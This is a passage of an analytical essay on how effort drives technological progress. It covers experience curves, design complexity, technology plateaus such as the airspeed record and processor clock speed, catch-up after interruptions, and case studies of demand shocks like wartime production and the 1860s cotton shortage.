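Cotton-Barratt derives the experience curve by assuming that the effort put into learning how to produce more cheaply is proportional to production, and that the effects of separate improvements multiply. If returns to that effort are logarithmic, each doubling of cumulative production brings the same number of improvements. If it brings two, and each cuts cost by 10.6%, the cost after a doubling is 0.894 × 0.894, or 80% of what it was. The derivation requires the effects to multiply. If each improvement instead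 subtracted 10 from an initial cost of 100, two per doubling would make the product free after five doublings.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the same mechanism explains both Moore's law and the rising cost of new drugs. In both industries, exponentially growing effort can produce improvements at a constant rate. Each improvement in chipmaking multiplies the earlier gains, so progress in transistors is exponential, whereas each new drug only adds one to the list, so the number approved each year is constant.

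The assumption that effort is proportional to production is convenient but may be wrong. A company might instead spend a fixed share of its revenue on improvement, and revenue grows more slowly than output when prices fall. In the example where output doubles every two years, revenue would grow only 1.6-fold in that time if price fell in proportion to cost. Cost would then fall by 28% with each doubling of revenue, compared with 20% with each doubling of output. Magee and colleagues confirmed that the exponent depends on the measure of effort, but the rate of progress over time does not.

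The choice can make a large difference. The difficulty exponent β in the previous section's growth equation equals 1/α. The table's figures for transistors give a β of about 1.2, compared with 0.2 when economists counted researchers. The gap arises mainly because production grew much faster than research staff, though the first estimate also measures progress by cost and the second by density. A typical 80% curve has a β of about 3.1.

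### Why complex designs improve more slowly

McNerney and colleagues derive the curve from random search, without assuming logarithmic returns. They treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. In each attempt at innovation, an engineer changes a randomly chosen component, which gives that component and every component that depends on it a new, randomly drawn cost. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of these components falls.

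In the simplest case, a component is independent of the others, and each attempt gives it a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. As in the earlier model of random search, cost is then inversely proportional to the number of attempts. Each time the cost halves, an attempt is half as likely to lower it further, so the next halving takes about twice as many attempts.

If each change affects three components, all three draws have to turn out well together. Halving the costs now makes a successful attempt eight times as rare, and each further halving takes eight times as many attempts. More generally, if each change affects d components, cost follows a power law with the exponent:

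α = 1/(γd)

Here γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component, and equals 1 in the examples above. When γd is 3, cost falls by 21% with each doubling of attempts, which is close to the typical experience curve. If effort is measured in attempts, γd is the difficulty exponent β, so the model gives an engineering reason why β differs between technologies. The total number of components does not affect the exponent, but a design with more components takes longer to start following the power law.

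In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. In the model, the components that are hardest to improve eventually determine how fast the total cost falls, because they make up a growing share of it as everything else gets cheaper. The total cost falls fairly smoothly if several components are equally hard to improve, but if a single component is the hardest, the cost can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly.

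*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) uses the same idea to explain why machinery improves more slowly than electronics. It cites the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that machines that carry power are hard to divide into independent parts. One part often has to do several jobs to keep the machine a reasonable size, and parts that pass power to each other have to match. In Woo and Magee's data, the power per kilogram of electric motors rose by 2.9% a year, compared with 36% for the number of transistors on a microprocessor.

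But Basnet and Magee attribute the exponential trend itself to a stock of ideas shared by inventors in every field. In their model, this stock grows exponentially because people combine old ideas into new ones, and a technology's design determines only how much of that growth it can use. A field whose own effort was flat could keep improving exponentially as long as inventors elsewhere kept adding to the stock, which would explain the domains where patents and performance did not move together. McNerney and colleagues' model does not include ideas from other fields, so a constant number of attempts a year leads to ever slower progress. In practice, engineers can counter this by redesigning a product so that its parts depend less on one another.

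### When costs rise with experience

The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on a satellite. According to Farmer and Lafond, solar capacity cost $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the decades covered by their data, electricity from new American nuclear plants generally became two or three times as expensive, even though the industry kept building more plants. For several decades, experts forecast only about a third of the actual cost.

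(Farmer and Lafond's table gives an average increase of 13% a year over 20 years of nuclear data, which would amount to a twelvefold rise. Such an average depends only on the first and last years, so unusual costs in either could explain the difference.)

People disagree about why this happened. One explanation is that governments demanded safer plants, sometimes after construction had begun. Farmer and Lafond mention that making electricity cleaner and safer has raised the cost of both coal and nuclear power. In that case, the cost per kilowatt-hour understates progress, as unadjusted price indexes did for lamps. Others blame the industry for building larger and more complicated reactors and changing the design so often that crews could rarely repeat their work.

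McNerney and colleagues' model could explain why such a complex technology would improve slowly, but not why its cost would rise, because the engineers in the model reject every change that raises the cost. In practice, regulators and customers can require such changes. Builders may well have learned from each plant while new requirements added more to the cost than the learning saved, and a chart of cost against the number of plants shows only the net effect.

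## Technologies that stopped improving

Many technologies stop improving for years or decades at a time. AI Impacts, a research group that collects histories of technology to help forecast AI, lists 18 such plateaus in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). They last 21 years on average and come from eleven measures of performance, from the fuel efficiency of tractors to the height of the tallest structure. In two of the 18, particle accelerators kept improving, but slowly, and several others were still going on when the data ended. The group picked out the plateaus by eye from histories it already had, so the list can't be used to estimate how common plateaus are.

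A logarithmic curve never goes flat, so logarithmic progress alone can't explain why a technology stops improving completely. The technology may have reached a physical limit, the next improvement may have become too expensive, or people may have lost the incentive to pay for it.

### Telling the causes apart

People stop working on a technology when the next step costs more than it is worth to them, so rising cost and lost incentive are easy to confuse. Suppose a faster aircraft would cost $1 billion to develop and buyers would pay $2 billion for it. The project ends if the cost rises to $3 billion, or if buyers will now pay only $500 million. Work stops in both cases, so an outsider can tell them apart only by knowing whether the development cost or the amount buyers would pay has changed.

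| Cause of the plateau | Effort when it begins | If someone then spends much more |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Continues or grows, with little result | Nothing improves until they switch to a design with a higher limit |
| Rising cost | Continues at first, but each step takes more of it | Progress resumes at a higher price per step |
| Lost incentive | Falls before progress slows | Progress resumes at about the old price per step |

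When returns are logarithmic, each equal improvement costs more than the last. Progress can plateau if the next improvement eventually costs more than anyone will pay.

### The airspeed record

The table gives some of the speed records that the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) has ratified for piloted aircraft that take off under their own power.

| Year | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (mph) | Average gain per year since the previous row (mph) |
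|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Santos-Dumont 14-bis | Propeller | 26 | – |
| 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Propeller | 469 | 14 |
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 606 | 21 |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | Jet | 822 | 22 |
| 1965 | Lockheed YF-12A | Jet | 2,070 | 129 |
| 1976 | Lockheed SR-71 | Jet | 2,193 | 11 |

Nobody has broken the 1976 airspeed record in the fifty years since. The sharpest acceleration came in 1956, when the British Fairey Delta 2 raised the record by more than 300 mph in one flight. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that this gain equaled 19 years of progress at the earlier rate. Because the record sped up for sixty years and then almost stopped, it doesn't fit a logarithmic curve, which slows from the start.

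The series combines different kinds of engine. A propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound, and jets avoided that limit. Once air forces had jets, they had little reason to build faster propeller aircraft. The record for piston-engine aircraft rose only from 469 mph in 1939 to 483 mph in 1969, when a racing pilot broke it in a modified naval fighter.

Records also depend on when someone tries to set them. The SR-71 had been in service for ten years when it set the speed record in 1976. Its pilot, Eldon Joersz, recalls in FAI's *Eldon Joersz* (2016) that nobody doubted the aircraft could break the record. Some people thought it was too expensive to keep flying, others wanted to keep it in the public eye, and the Air Force looked for records it could break on a normal training mission. Rhodes (2011) adds in *Absolute Blackbirds* that several pilots flew faster than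 the official record on other occasions. So top speed had probably stopped rising by the late 1960s, earlier than the record's date suggests.

### Was anyone willing to pay for more speed?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about AI forecasts, says progress stopped because the last type of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h (2,200 mph) and there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything better.

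The limit was heat. Air that an aircraft brings to rest against itself warms up to a temperature of:

T₀ = T (1 + 0.2 M²)

T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the Mach number, the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At the SR-71's record altitude of 80,600 feet, the air is about 221 K, or −52°C. At Mach 3.3, the formula gives about 430°C. Joersz says the engine's compressor had a limit of 427°C, which he reached at about Mach 3.29. At Mach 5, the air would have been about 1,050°C.

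This limit applied to one kind of engine. A ramjet has no compressor because its forward speed compresses the air. Astral Codex Ten calls the SR-71's engines ramjets, whereas FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists them as turbojets. They were partly both, since about 80% of the thrust at Mach 3.2 came from the inlet and ejector around the engine's core, according to Osborn in *How Famous SR-71 Engine Hit Mach 3+ and Outran Missiles*.

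Faster aircraft already existed. In 1967, the piloted, rocket-powered X-15 reached Mach 6.7, or 4,520 mph. The table omits it because another aircraft carried it into the air. In 2004, an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached 6,755 mph after a similar launch. Flight at two or three times the record speed is therefore physically possible.

But the next step was difficult. A pure ramjet can't get an aircraft off the ground by itself, so the aircraft would need a second set of engines or a carrier aircraft. Air & Space's *X-15 Walkaround* notes that the X-15's flights lasted only about ten minutes each. On its fastest flight, the X-15 had a coating designed to burn away, but heat damage still caused it to lose a dummy engine, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 3, 1967*.

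Demand weakened too. Joersz told Rhodes that after 1976 the emphasis in aerospace shifted from speed and altitude to manoeuvrability and stealth. Osborn reports in *How Did The Famous SR-71 Blackbird Reach Mach 3.2?* that the US government cancelled the SR-71 in the 1990s because it was expensive and the slower U-2 could do its job.

Astral Codex Ten's explanation is therefore plausible, but it's unclear from these accounts how much of the stagnation was due to cost and how much to lost demand. It would be more useful to estimate what a Mach 4 successor would have cost in 1970, and what the Air Force would have paid for it, than to add another record.

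Even the old speed would now be expensive to regain. Centrum.cz's *Vrátí se SR-71 Blackbird do vzduchu?* (2026), a Czech news article on rumours that NASA may fly an SR-71 again, reports that nobody makes the aircraft's special fuel any more and that most people who knew the aircraft have retired or died. In the formula for logarithmic returns, past effort never loses its value, but a field can lose some of what it has learned.

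### Supersonic passengers

Airline passengers can no longer fly as fast as they could before 2003, when Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner that flew at twice the speed of sound, retired. Concorde carried about 100 people and burned roughly as much fuel crossing the Atlantic as a jumbo jet carrying four times as many.

Regulation also reduced the market for civil supersonic aircraft. In 1973, the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land to protect the public from sonic booms. Without overland routes, a manufacturer could expect to sell fewer aircraft and had to recover more of its development costs from each one. The ban can't explain why the airspeed record almost stopped rising, though, because that happened before 1973 and military aircraft set the record.

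The FAA now wants to lift the ban. Its proposal would allow any supersonic flight whose boom reaches the ground with a pressure of no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). One way to stay within this limit is Mach cutoff, in which the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards. A demonstrator built by the company Boom Supersonic flew this way in 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026). The FAA still has to write rules for take-off and landing, and hopes to finish by mid-2027.

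If airlines then buy supersonic aircraft in large numbers, the ban was probably a major obstacle. If they don't, operating cost is a better explanation. Either way, we would learn little about top speed, because Mach cutoff works only slightly above the speed of sound.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Desktop processors' clock speeds rose nearly sixtyfold between 1993 and 2004, from about 66 million steps a second (66 MHz) to 3.8 billion (3.8 GHz). Twenty years later, the fastest ran at only about 6 GHz.

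The cause was heat. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is roughly proportional to:

C V² f

C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, each new generation of chips had transistors about 30% narrower, so twice as many fitted into the same area. Capacitance and voltage also fell by about 30%, and designers could raise the clock speed by about 40%. Each transistor then used half as much power, so a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area produced no more heat per square centimetre.

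This stopped working when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that run on very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If voltage stays the same while everything else changes as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, and heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation.

Designers responded by putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Reducing both voltage and clock speed by 20% cuts a core's power to about 0.8³, or 51%, of its original level, so two slower cores use roughly as much power as one fast core and can do up to 1.6 times as much work. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) note that clock speed, power and single-core performance all levelled off or slowed sharply, while the number of transistors kept growing.

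More cores are an imperfect substitute for faster ones, because some work has to happen in order. If a tenth of a program can't be split up, it will never run more than ten times as fast as it does on one core, however many cores are added. Someone running such a program would think that progress had nearly stopped, while someone rendering films or training AI models would hardly notice a problem.

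Processor clock speeds levelled off around 6 GHz because of the limits of ordinary cooling at a price most buyers will pay. Hobbyists have pushed chips above 8 GHz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen or helium. Lost incentive is a poor explanation for the plateau, since buyers still wanted faster processors and Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chips kept growing throughout the period.

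### Heat engines

Heat engines have a ceiling that engineers can calculate. An engine takes heat from something hot, turns some of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. Its efficiency, the share of heat that becomes work, can't exceed the Carnot limit:

maximum efficiency = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

Both temperatures are in kelvin. No design can get around this limit, but a hotter engine has a higher one.

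Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 turned about 0.5% of the energy in its coal into work. James Watt's engines reached perhaps 3% later that century. By 1960, the average American steam power plant was about 33% efficient, and the best modern combined-cycle plants reach about 64%.

AI Impacts reports that the average efficiency of steam plants stalled for five years from 1933, for five more from 1943, and again from 1960 until the data end in 1970. The second stall began during the Second World War, when researchers had other priorities. The Carnot limit can't fully explain the last stall. With steam at 540°C and cooling water at 30°C, the limit is about 63%, almost twice the average plant's efficiency. Hotter steam would have helped, but it weakens ordinary steel, and the alloys that can withstand it were expensive while fuel was cheap.

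Combined-cycle plants made further progress by adding a different engine. They burn gas in a turbine at around 1,500°C and use its hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. If the gas turbine turns 40% of the heat into work and the steam turbine turns 38% of the rest, the plant is 63% efficient.

At 1,500°C, the Carnot limit is about 83%, so a plant that is 64% efficient could get at most about 30% more energy from the same fuel without running hotter. Efficiency has doubled seven times since Newcomen and can't double again at any temperature, because that would exceed 100%. More effort can still bring small gains, but returns this close to a limit must be worse than logarithmic.

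### Research and productivity on American farms

American agriculture comes closest to a test of low innovation pressure, because its research effort stayed roughly flat for years. In *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?*, Clancy says this stagnation began in about 1980. Farm productivity kept growing after that, but more slowly.

He measures this by total factor productivity (TFP), counting land, labour, machinery and chemicals as inputs. Two teams of economists have estimated it, one at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and an academic-led one called InSTEPP. They disagree about the 1980s, but both found that TFP growth over twenty-year periods fell from 40–50% at first to 20–30% at the end, or from about 1.9% a year to about 1.1%.

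The slowdown should have come well after research stagnated, because farmers take years to adopt new technology. Clancy cites Baldos and colleagues (2019), who estimated that research has its largest effect on farm productivity after about twenty years. If so, research that stagnated from 1980 should have slowed TFP growth from about 2000. The USDA figures fit this prediction. In the InSTEPP figures, the slowdown starts in the 1990s, which is too early for stagnating research to be the whole explanation.

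The growth equation used earlier for chips and crops gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. Suppose research effort had grown by 3% a year before it went flat, TFP had been rising steadily by 45% every twenty years, and the effect of flat research arrived all at once in 2000. TFP would then have risen by 34% over the next twenty years. If research effort had previously grown by 5% a year, TFP would have risen by 29%. Flat effort with logarithmic returns could therefore explain much of the slowdown, though probably not all of it.

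Clancy's other main explanation is that agriculture depends on ideas from elsewhere. He and his colleagues found that most ideas in patented farm technologies came from outside agricultural research. Cars, electricity and modern chemistry transformed cities first and farms decades later. The slowdown of innovation in the rest of the economy may have reached farms after a similar delay, and it would then have slowed agricultural progress even if agricultural research had kept growing.

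Part of the slowdown could also come from how TFP is measured. A worse climate or more pests would reduce TFP without any change in technology, although Clancy doubts that this changes the overall result. Farmers who switch to less polluting methods may appear less productive, because TFP usually doesn't count pollution.

Whether progress has slowed also depends on the unit. Corn yields rose by a constant 38.5 bushels per acre every twenty years between 1970 and 2021, so their growth slowed only in percentage terms. However, corn is not a clear example of low pressure to innovate, because research on corn seed grew several-fold while agricultural research as a whole stagnated.

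One could separate these explanations by comparing states or countries whose agricultural research stagnated at different times. Research would be the likelier cause if each slowed about twenty years after its own research did, and the delayed effect of innovation elsewhere would be likelier if they all slowed together.

### Slowing or stopping?

Growth in farm productivity slowed roughly as logarithmic returns predict, whereas the airspeed record and processor clock speed stalled more abruptly. A sudden stop usually means that effort collapsed or that a particular design reached its limit.

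Records are an exception, because they rise in jumps even when the underlying search is steady. In the model of random search, suppose a field has made the same number of attempts every year for t years. The best attempt over the next s years is then equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole period, so the chance that nobody sets a new record in those s years is:

t / (t + s)

After seventy years of steady attempts, the chance of no new record in the next fifty is 70/120, or 58%. A gap as long as the one in airspeed therefore wouldn't by itself show that people had stopped trying. But this model predicts only a handful of records in the first seventy years, and pilots set dozens. Effort must have been growing and technology improving quickly for much of that time, so the later gap is harder to explain by steady effort alone.

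### Catching up after an interruption

If an outside event stops work on a technology for ten years, progress might resume where it left off, or it might quickly return to its old trend because engines, materials or other inputs have improved in the meantime. People who debate a pause in AI development call this stored-up potential an overhang.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for historical cases of overhang in a database of 135 technologies and in 21 of the group's own case studies, several hundred graphs in total. To count, a technology had to show a clear trend, then a pause caused by something external, such as war or regulation, and then rapid growth back towards the old trend because of better inputs. It also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

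AI Impacts (2019) found one partial case, the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines developed for aircraft. The record, which had recently been rising by 1.8 mph a year, then rose by 164 mph a year. The burst lasted about two years, fell slightly short of the old trend and ended in another plateau. Few people spent much money on the record, and a more important technology might have adopted jet engines sooner.

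Other candidates failed for different reasons. Progress in fibre-optic cables paused and then caught up, but the pause came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three design changes at once. For alcohol before and after Prohibition in the United States, AI Impacts could find no data on production costs. A reader commenting on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* on the forum LessWrong suggested warships after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s. The post's author found a possible match for the US navy but concluded that the data were too unreliable to use.

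AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely, and by the time they do, investors and skilled workers may have moved to other fields. A pause can also slow the improvement of inputs if the paused technology accounted for much of the demand for them. Racing teams, by contrast, bought almost none of the world's jet engines, so jet engines improved just as fast without that demand.

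If progress depends only on a field's own cumulative effort, a pause should delay every later gain by the length of the pause, with no catching up afterwards. But if much progress comes from a stock of ideas that all fields share, as Basnet and Magee propose, a field should often advance quickly when work resumes. The lack of clear examples of this favours the first view only slightly, because AI Impacts doesn't report how many of its several hundred graphs contained an outside interruption. If only five or ten did, finding one partial case would be weak evidence that catching up is unusual.

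## What happens when demand or funding rises

If progress in a technology slows when people stop increasing their effort, it should speed up when they increase it again. This is hard to test because progress also attracts buyers and investors. Economists therefore look for events, such as wars and blockades, that change demand for reasons unrelated to the technology's prospects.

### How money becomes inventions

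Higher innovation pressure can add people to the problems a field is already working on, which moves the field further along the same return curve. It can draw people away from another field, which then slows down. It can also lead funders to back an approach with a different return curve, as when governments funded jet engines instead of better propellers.

Moving people between fields changes total progress if some fields have received more effort than others. With logarithmic returns and one gain per doubling of effort, an extra unit of effort adds about 1.44/R of a gain, where R is the effort so far. Moving one unit from a field with R = 100 to a field with R = 10 loses about 0.014 of a gain in the older field and adds about 0.14 in the younger one. A crash programme that moves people from the younger field to the older one would lose about ten times as much progress as it adds.

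Extra money may also bring few extra inventions. In *The Supply of Inventors and Inventions*, the economist Machlup (1962) described four reasons. Doubling spending on inventors hires fewer than twice as many, because attracting more of them requires higher pay. The newcomers tend to be less able, more people end up solving the same problem, and companies use a smaller share of the resulting inventions. If a 1% increase in input at each of these four steps raised output by 0.8%, doubling the money would bring only 33% more inventions into use.

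Duplication happens because the stock of knowledge and the list of known problems are fixed at any moment. Machlup treated this separately from whether inventing gets harder over the years. In Jones's growth equation, duplication makes λ less than 1, while growing difficulty makes β greater than zero. Duplication is the main problem for a crash programme, and growing difficulty is the main one for a field that expands slowly over decades.

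Machlup also described cases where returns increase. A country with very little research may have too few specialists for them to help one another. A fundamental discovery can open up so many new problems to work on that a workforce that had been duplicating its efforts becomes too small. But he warned that the new problems may be harder than the old ones, so having more to invent doesn't necessarily make inventing easier.

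He expected that in the short run most new industrial researchers would come from teaching and basic research. More industrial invention now could therefore mean fewer fundamental discoveries and trained inventors later.

### What a larger budget should achieve

Suppose one field has received one unit of effort a year for 50 years and another for two years, and both then permanently double their annual effort. The table shows the results if returns are logarithmic, with each doubling of cumulative effort producing one unit of gain. The lead is how far ahead a field is of where it would have been without the increase.

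| Years after the increase | Old field: lead, in gains | Old field: pace compared with just before | New field: lead, in gains | New field: pace compared with just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 192% | 0.42 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 167% | 0.78 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 143% | 0.87 | 18% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 67% | 0.97 | 4% |

Both fields immediately progress twice as fast, and in both the lead approaches one gain but never exceeds it. The lead reaches half a gain in less than a year and a half in the new field and in 35 years in the old one.

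Simply comparing progress before and after the increase would be very misleading. After five years, the old field is still progressing much faster than it was before the increase, so the extra money looks well spent. The new field has slowed to a third of its earlier pace, but it has gained about six times as much from the extra money as the old field has. Only a comparison with similar fields that received no increase would show this difference in gains.

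The lead depends on how many years' worth of its current budget a field has already used, which may be very different from its age. A field whose effort has long grown by 20% a year has used only about five years' worth, even if it is a century old. The lead is also smaller if some of the extra money doesn't produce useful work. If doubling the budget produces only 33% more useful work, the lead never exceeds 0.41 of a gain.

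### American factories in the Second World War

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies American war production because the armed forces ordered what they needed on the battlefield, largely regardless of price. Output also rose and then fell, which made it easier to separate the effects of experience and time.

Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per car kept falling. Accumulated experience can explain this, but economies of scale can't, because output was shrinking.

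In each of three datasets, the three economists divided the fall in cost between growth in cumulative production and a time trend, which covers everything that lowered costs regardless of how many units a factory had made.

| Data | Fall in cost per month | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, after allowing for time | Share of the total fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
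| Unit cost of 523 military products | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices of seven army branches | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

In the labour data, cumulative production grew by about 20% a month, and each 1% of growth cut labour hours per unit by about 0.22%. Experience therefore accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the monthly fall in hours per unit, and time for the other 2.2. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and time were of roughly similar importance.

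More demand lowered costs, but an ordinary experience curve would have exaggerated the effect because it leaves out the time trend. For the 523 products, this omission raises the estimated fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production from 4% to 7%.

Some of the estimates are fragile. The contract prices show no effect of experience if each branch has its own time trend, although the margin of error is large. The results also depend on how much factories had made of each product before the war, which Lafond and colleagues often had to estimate. Other plausible estimates tend to give time a larger share, up to about 70%.

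We can't infer from the time trend how fast costs would have fallen under low pressure. The whole American economy was mobilising, so a factory with few orders could still benefit from better machine tools or methods that busier factories had worked out. Military research was also growing very fast, but the study has no monthly research data for each product, so it tests the effect of production experience, not of research effort.

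Many of the savings came from methods that already existed. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes Ethan Ilzetzki's study of individual aircraft plants. Plants became more productive when they received more orders, especially those already working closest to capacity. They adopted production lines, outsourced work and found ways to reduce absences and resignations, all of which had already worked in other industries. A factory can switch from building aircraft by hand to using a production line only once, so a burst of progress like this is weak evidence of what the next increase in demand would achieve.

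### The cotton shortage of the 1860s

In 1860, 77% of Britain's imported raw cotton came from the United States. When the Union navy blockaded the South during the American Civil War, British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare.

Hanlon (2013), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, used British patents to measure how inventors responded. Patents for cotton gins, which separate the fibres from the seeds, rose by 11 to 17 a year, depending on the estimation method. That is a large increase, since inventors filed only 122 gin patents between 1855 and 1876. Patents for machines that loosen and clean the fibres also rose, but the increase did not appear in every test.

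Inventors seem to have been trying to make Indian cotton usable, rather than to save cotton in general. Patents for combing machines, which wasted the most cotton, did not increase. Wool, linen and silk patents did not show a similar rise either, so a broader change in patenting probably wasn't responsible.

Inventors may have shifted some of the effort from other textile machines. For 1862 to 1865, Hanlon estimates about 14 more gin patents a year than in the years before and after the war, and 8 more for loosening and cleaning machines. Patents for bearings, rollers and finishing fell by a total of about 10 a year. This is only weak evidence that inventors switched, because none of the three declines is statistically significant and one patent can belong to several categories.

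Some patents in 1861 probably covered ideas that inventors already had and that the blockade had made valuable. Gin patents didn't peak until 1863 and 1864, which would have given people time to invent something new, and they had returned to normal by 1868. More of the wartime gin patents were also good enough for their owners to pay an expensive renewal fee three years later.

Cotton prices provide some indirect evidence that the machines got better, which patents alone don't prove. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when its share of the supply rose. Its relative price recovered from 1863 and, according to the published version of *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015), returned to its pre-war level even though Indian cotton was still relatively more plentiful. This would make sense if the new machines had made Indian cotton more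 useful to mills, because mills would then have paid more for it.

Wartime demand had less effect on what people invented in the United States itself. In *The Continuity of Wartime Innovation*, Thomson studied firearms, shoemaking machinery and petroleum, and argues that wartime innovation in these industries grew out of pre-war firms, networks and inventors.

### Oil prices and the market for drugs

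The oil shocks of the 1970s made saving energy more valuable. In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), David Popp compared American energy patents with energy prices. He found that inventors patented more when prices were higher and when they had more useful earlier knowledge to build on.

*Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) estimates that energy-saving technology across the American economy began improving rapidly when the oil shocks hit. By its measure, as Clancy reads it, a barrel of oil in 2020 did the work of three barrels in 1950.

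Hassler and colleagues infer the state of technology from national output, energy's share of spending, and an assumption about how easily businesses can replace energy with labour and capital, not from direct measurements of engines or furnaces. If replacing energy is easier than they assume, some of the apparent progress is substitution. The oil shocks also affected every industry at once, so there is no comparison group like the wool and silk trades.

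Energy-saving progress may have come at the expense of other progress. Clancy notes that labour-saving technology tended to improve more slowly when energy-saving technology improved faster, although he has only three data points. Much of the benefit came after energy prices had fallen, so a study that ended with the crisis would have missed it.

In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American population to study how demand affects the development of new drugs. As a large generation grows older, the market for the drugs it needs expands for reasons unrelated to chemistry. They found that more new drugs then appear, and Hanlon cites their work as evidence that shifts in demand can be an important driver of new products. However, a count of new drugs doesn't measure how much they improve patients' health, and companies may just be switching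 from drugs for the young to drugs for the middle-aged.

The Covid-19 pandemic changed the market much more suddenly. The number of clinical trials rose sharply, almost entirely because of trials related to Covid. Most of these trials tested existing drugs against the new disease, and most failed. The vaccines that worked relied on decades of earlier research.

### Wartime research funding

During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development funded work on radar, the mass production of penicillin and many other projects. Gross and Sampat write in a 2020 review, quoted by Clancy, that "the time for basic research is before a crisis". Radar and the atomic bomb depended on prewar scientific breakthroughs, so the money sped up the use of existing knowledge more than it created new knowledge.

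With logarithmic returns, the lead from a temporary burst of effort should shrink over time. But in *America, Jump-Started*, their later study of the same agency, Gross and Sampat found that the places that had received more of its contracts went on to produce more patents for decades. The most likely explanation is that annual effort stayed higher after the contracts ended, because the new laboratories, companies and skilled workers remained and attracted others. Some of these workers must have come from other places, so the country as a whole probably gained less than the places that won contracts.

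### Does design matter more than effort?

In early studies, researchers credited most innovation to demand. Basnet and Magee point out that David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg re-examined those studies in 1979 and found that discoveries by scientists and inventors also played a strong role.

Basnet and Magee's model has no term for a field's funding or demand. It relies on a shared stock of ideas, how strongly the parts of a design affect one another, and scaling, which is how much performance changes when engineers change a dimension. Suppose new ideas let engineers make a part 10% shorter every year. Performance rises by 11% a year if it is inversely proportional to the part's length, but the same ideas raise it by 37% a year if it is inversely proportional to the cube of the length.

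This view is plausible because inventors borrow many ideas from outside their field. The Wright brothers compared flying with riding a bicycle, which made them realise that a pilot has to balance the aircraft actively, and they learned how to do it partly by watching birds. More money for aviation would not have created more technologies like the bicycle for them to learn from.

The shock studies appear to contradict this because they address a different question. They track one technology before and after a change in demand, usually over a few years, while Basnet and Magee compare the average progress of different technologies over decades. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year, and each doubling of cumulative effort lowers it by 20%. If companies permanently double their annual effort, the cost will eventually be 20% lower than it would have been. That is a large saving for buyers,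 but it equals only about two years of ordinary progress. Averaged over forty years, it would raise the rate of progress from 10% to at most 10.6% a year. Basnet and Magee are trying to explain rates ranging from 3% to 65%, so a difference this small would hardly show in their data.

Lafond and colleagues' wartime results fit both views, since the time trend could partly reflect ideas from other industries. Ideas shared across industries still take effort to produce. Doubling the research budget for electric motors alone may do little for motors, but doubling the budget for every field at once could speed up progress in all of them.

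The two views conflict over what happens when effort keeps growing. If returns are logarithmic, a field that doubles its effort every five years should progress much faster in the long run than a field with a similar design whose effort is flat. If design and shared ideas determine the rate, both fields should progress at about the same pace. None of the shocks described here lasted long enough to show which view is right.

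### From patents to performance

Most of these studies measure something that comes before better performance, such as patents, which record ideas, or clinical trials, which record attempts. Unit costs are closer to a measure of performance, but they miss changes in quality. For cotton gins, the ideal measure would be how much clean fibre a machine produced per hour.

The share of inventions that are useful may fall as the number of inventions rises. Machlup thought that busy managers would reject a growing proportion of them, and cited an estimate that 80 to 90% of patented inventions were never used. Jacob Schmookler replied in a comment on the paper that surveys had found that 40 to 60% were used commercially. If Machlup was right about the trend, doubling the number of patents less than doubles progress, whatever the exact share.

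No study described here tests the difference between old and new fields that logarithmic returns predict. A test would need several fields with different amounts of past research, a similar percentage increase in funding for each, and a measure of performance over the following decades. Lafond and colleagues come closest, having studied products that ranged from new weapons to ordinary clothing. But they assume cost depends on the logarithm of cumulative production and do not compare this with other curves.

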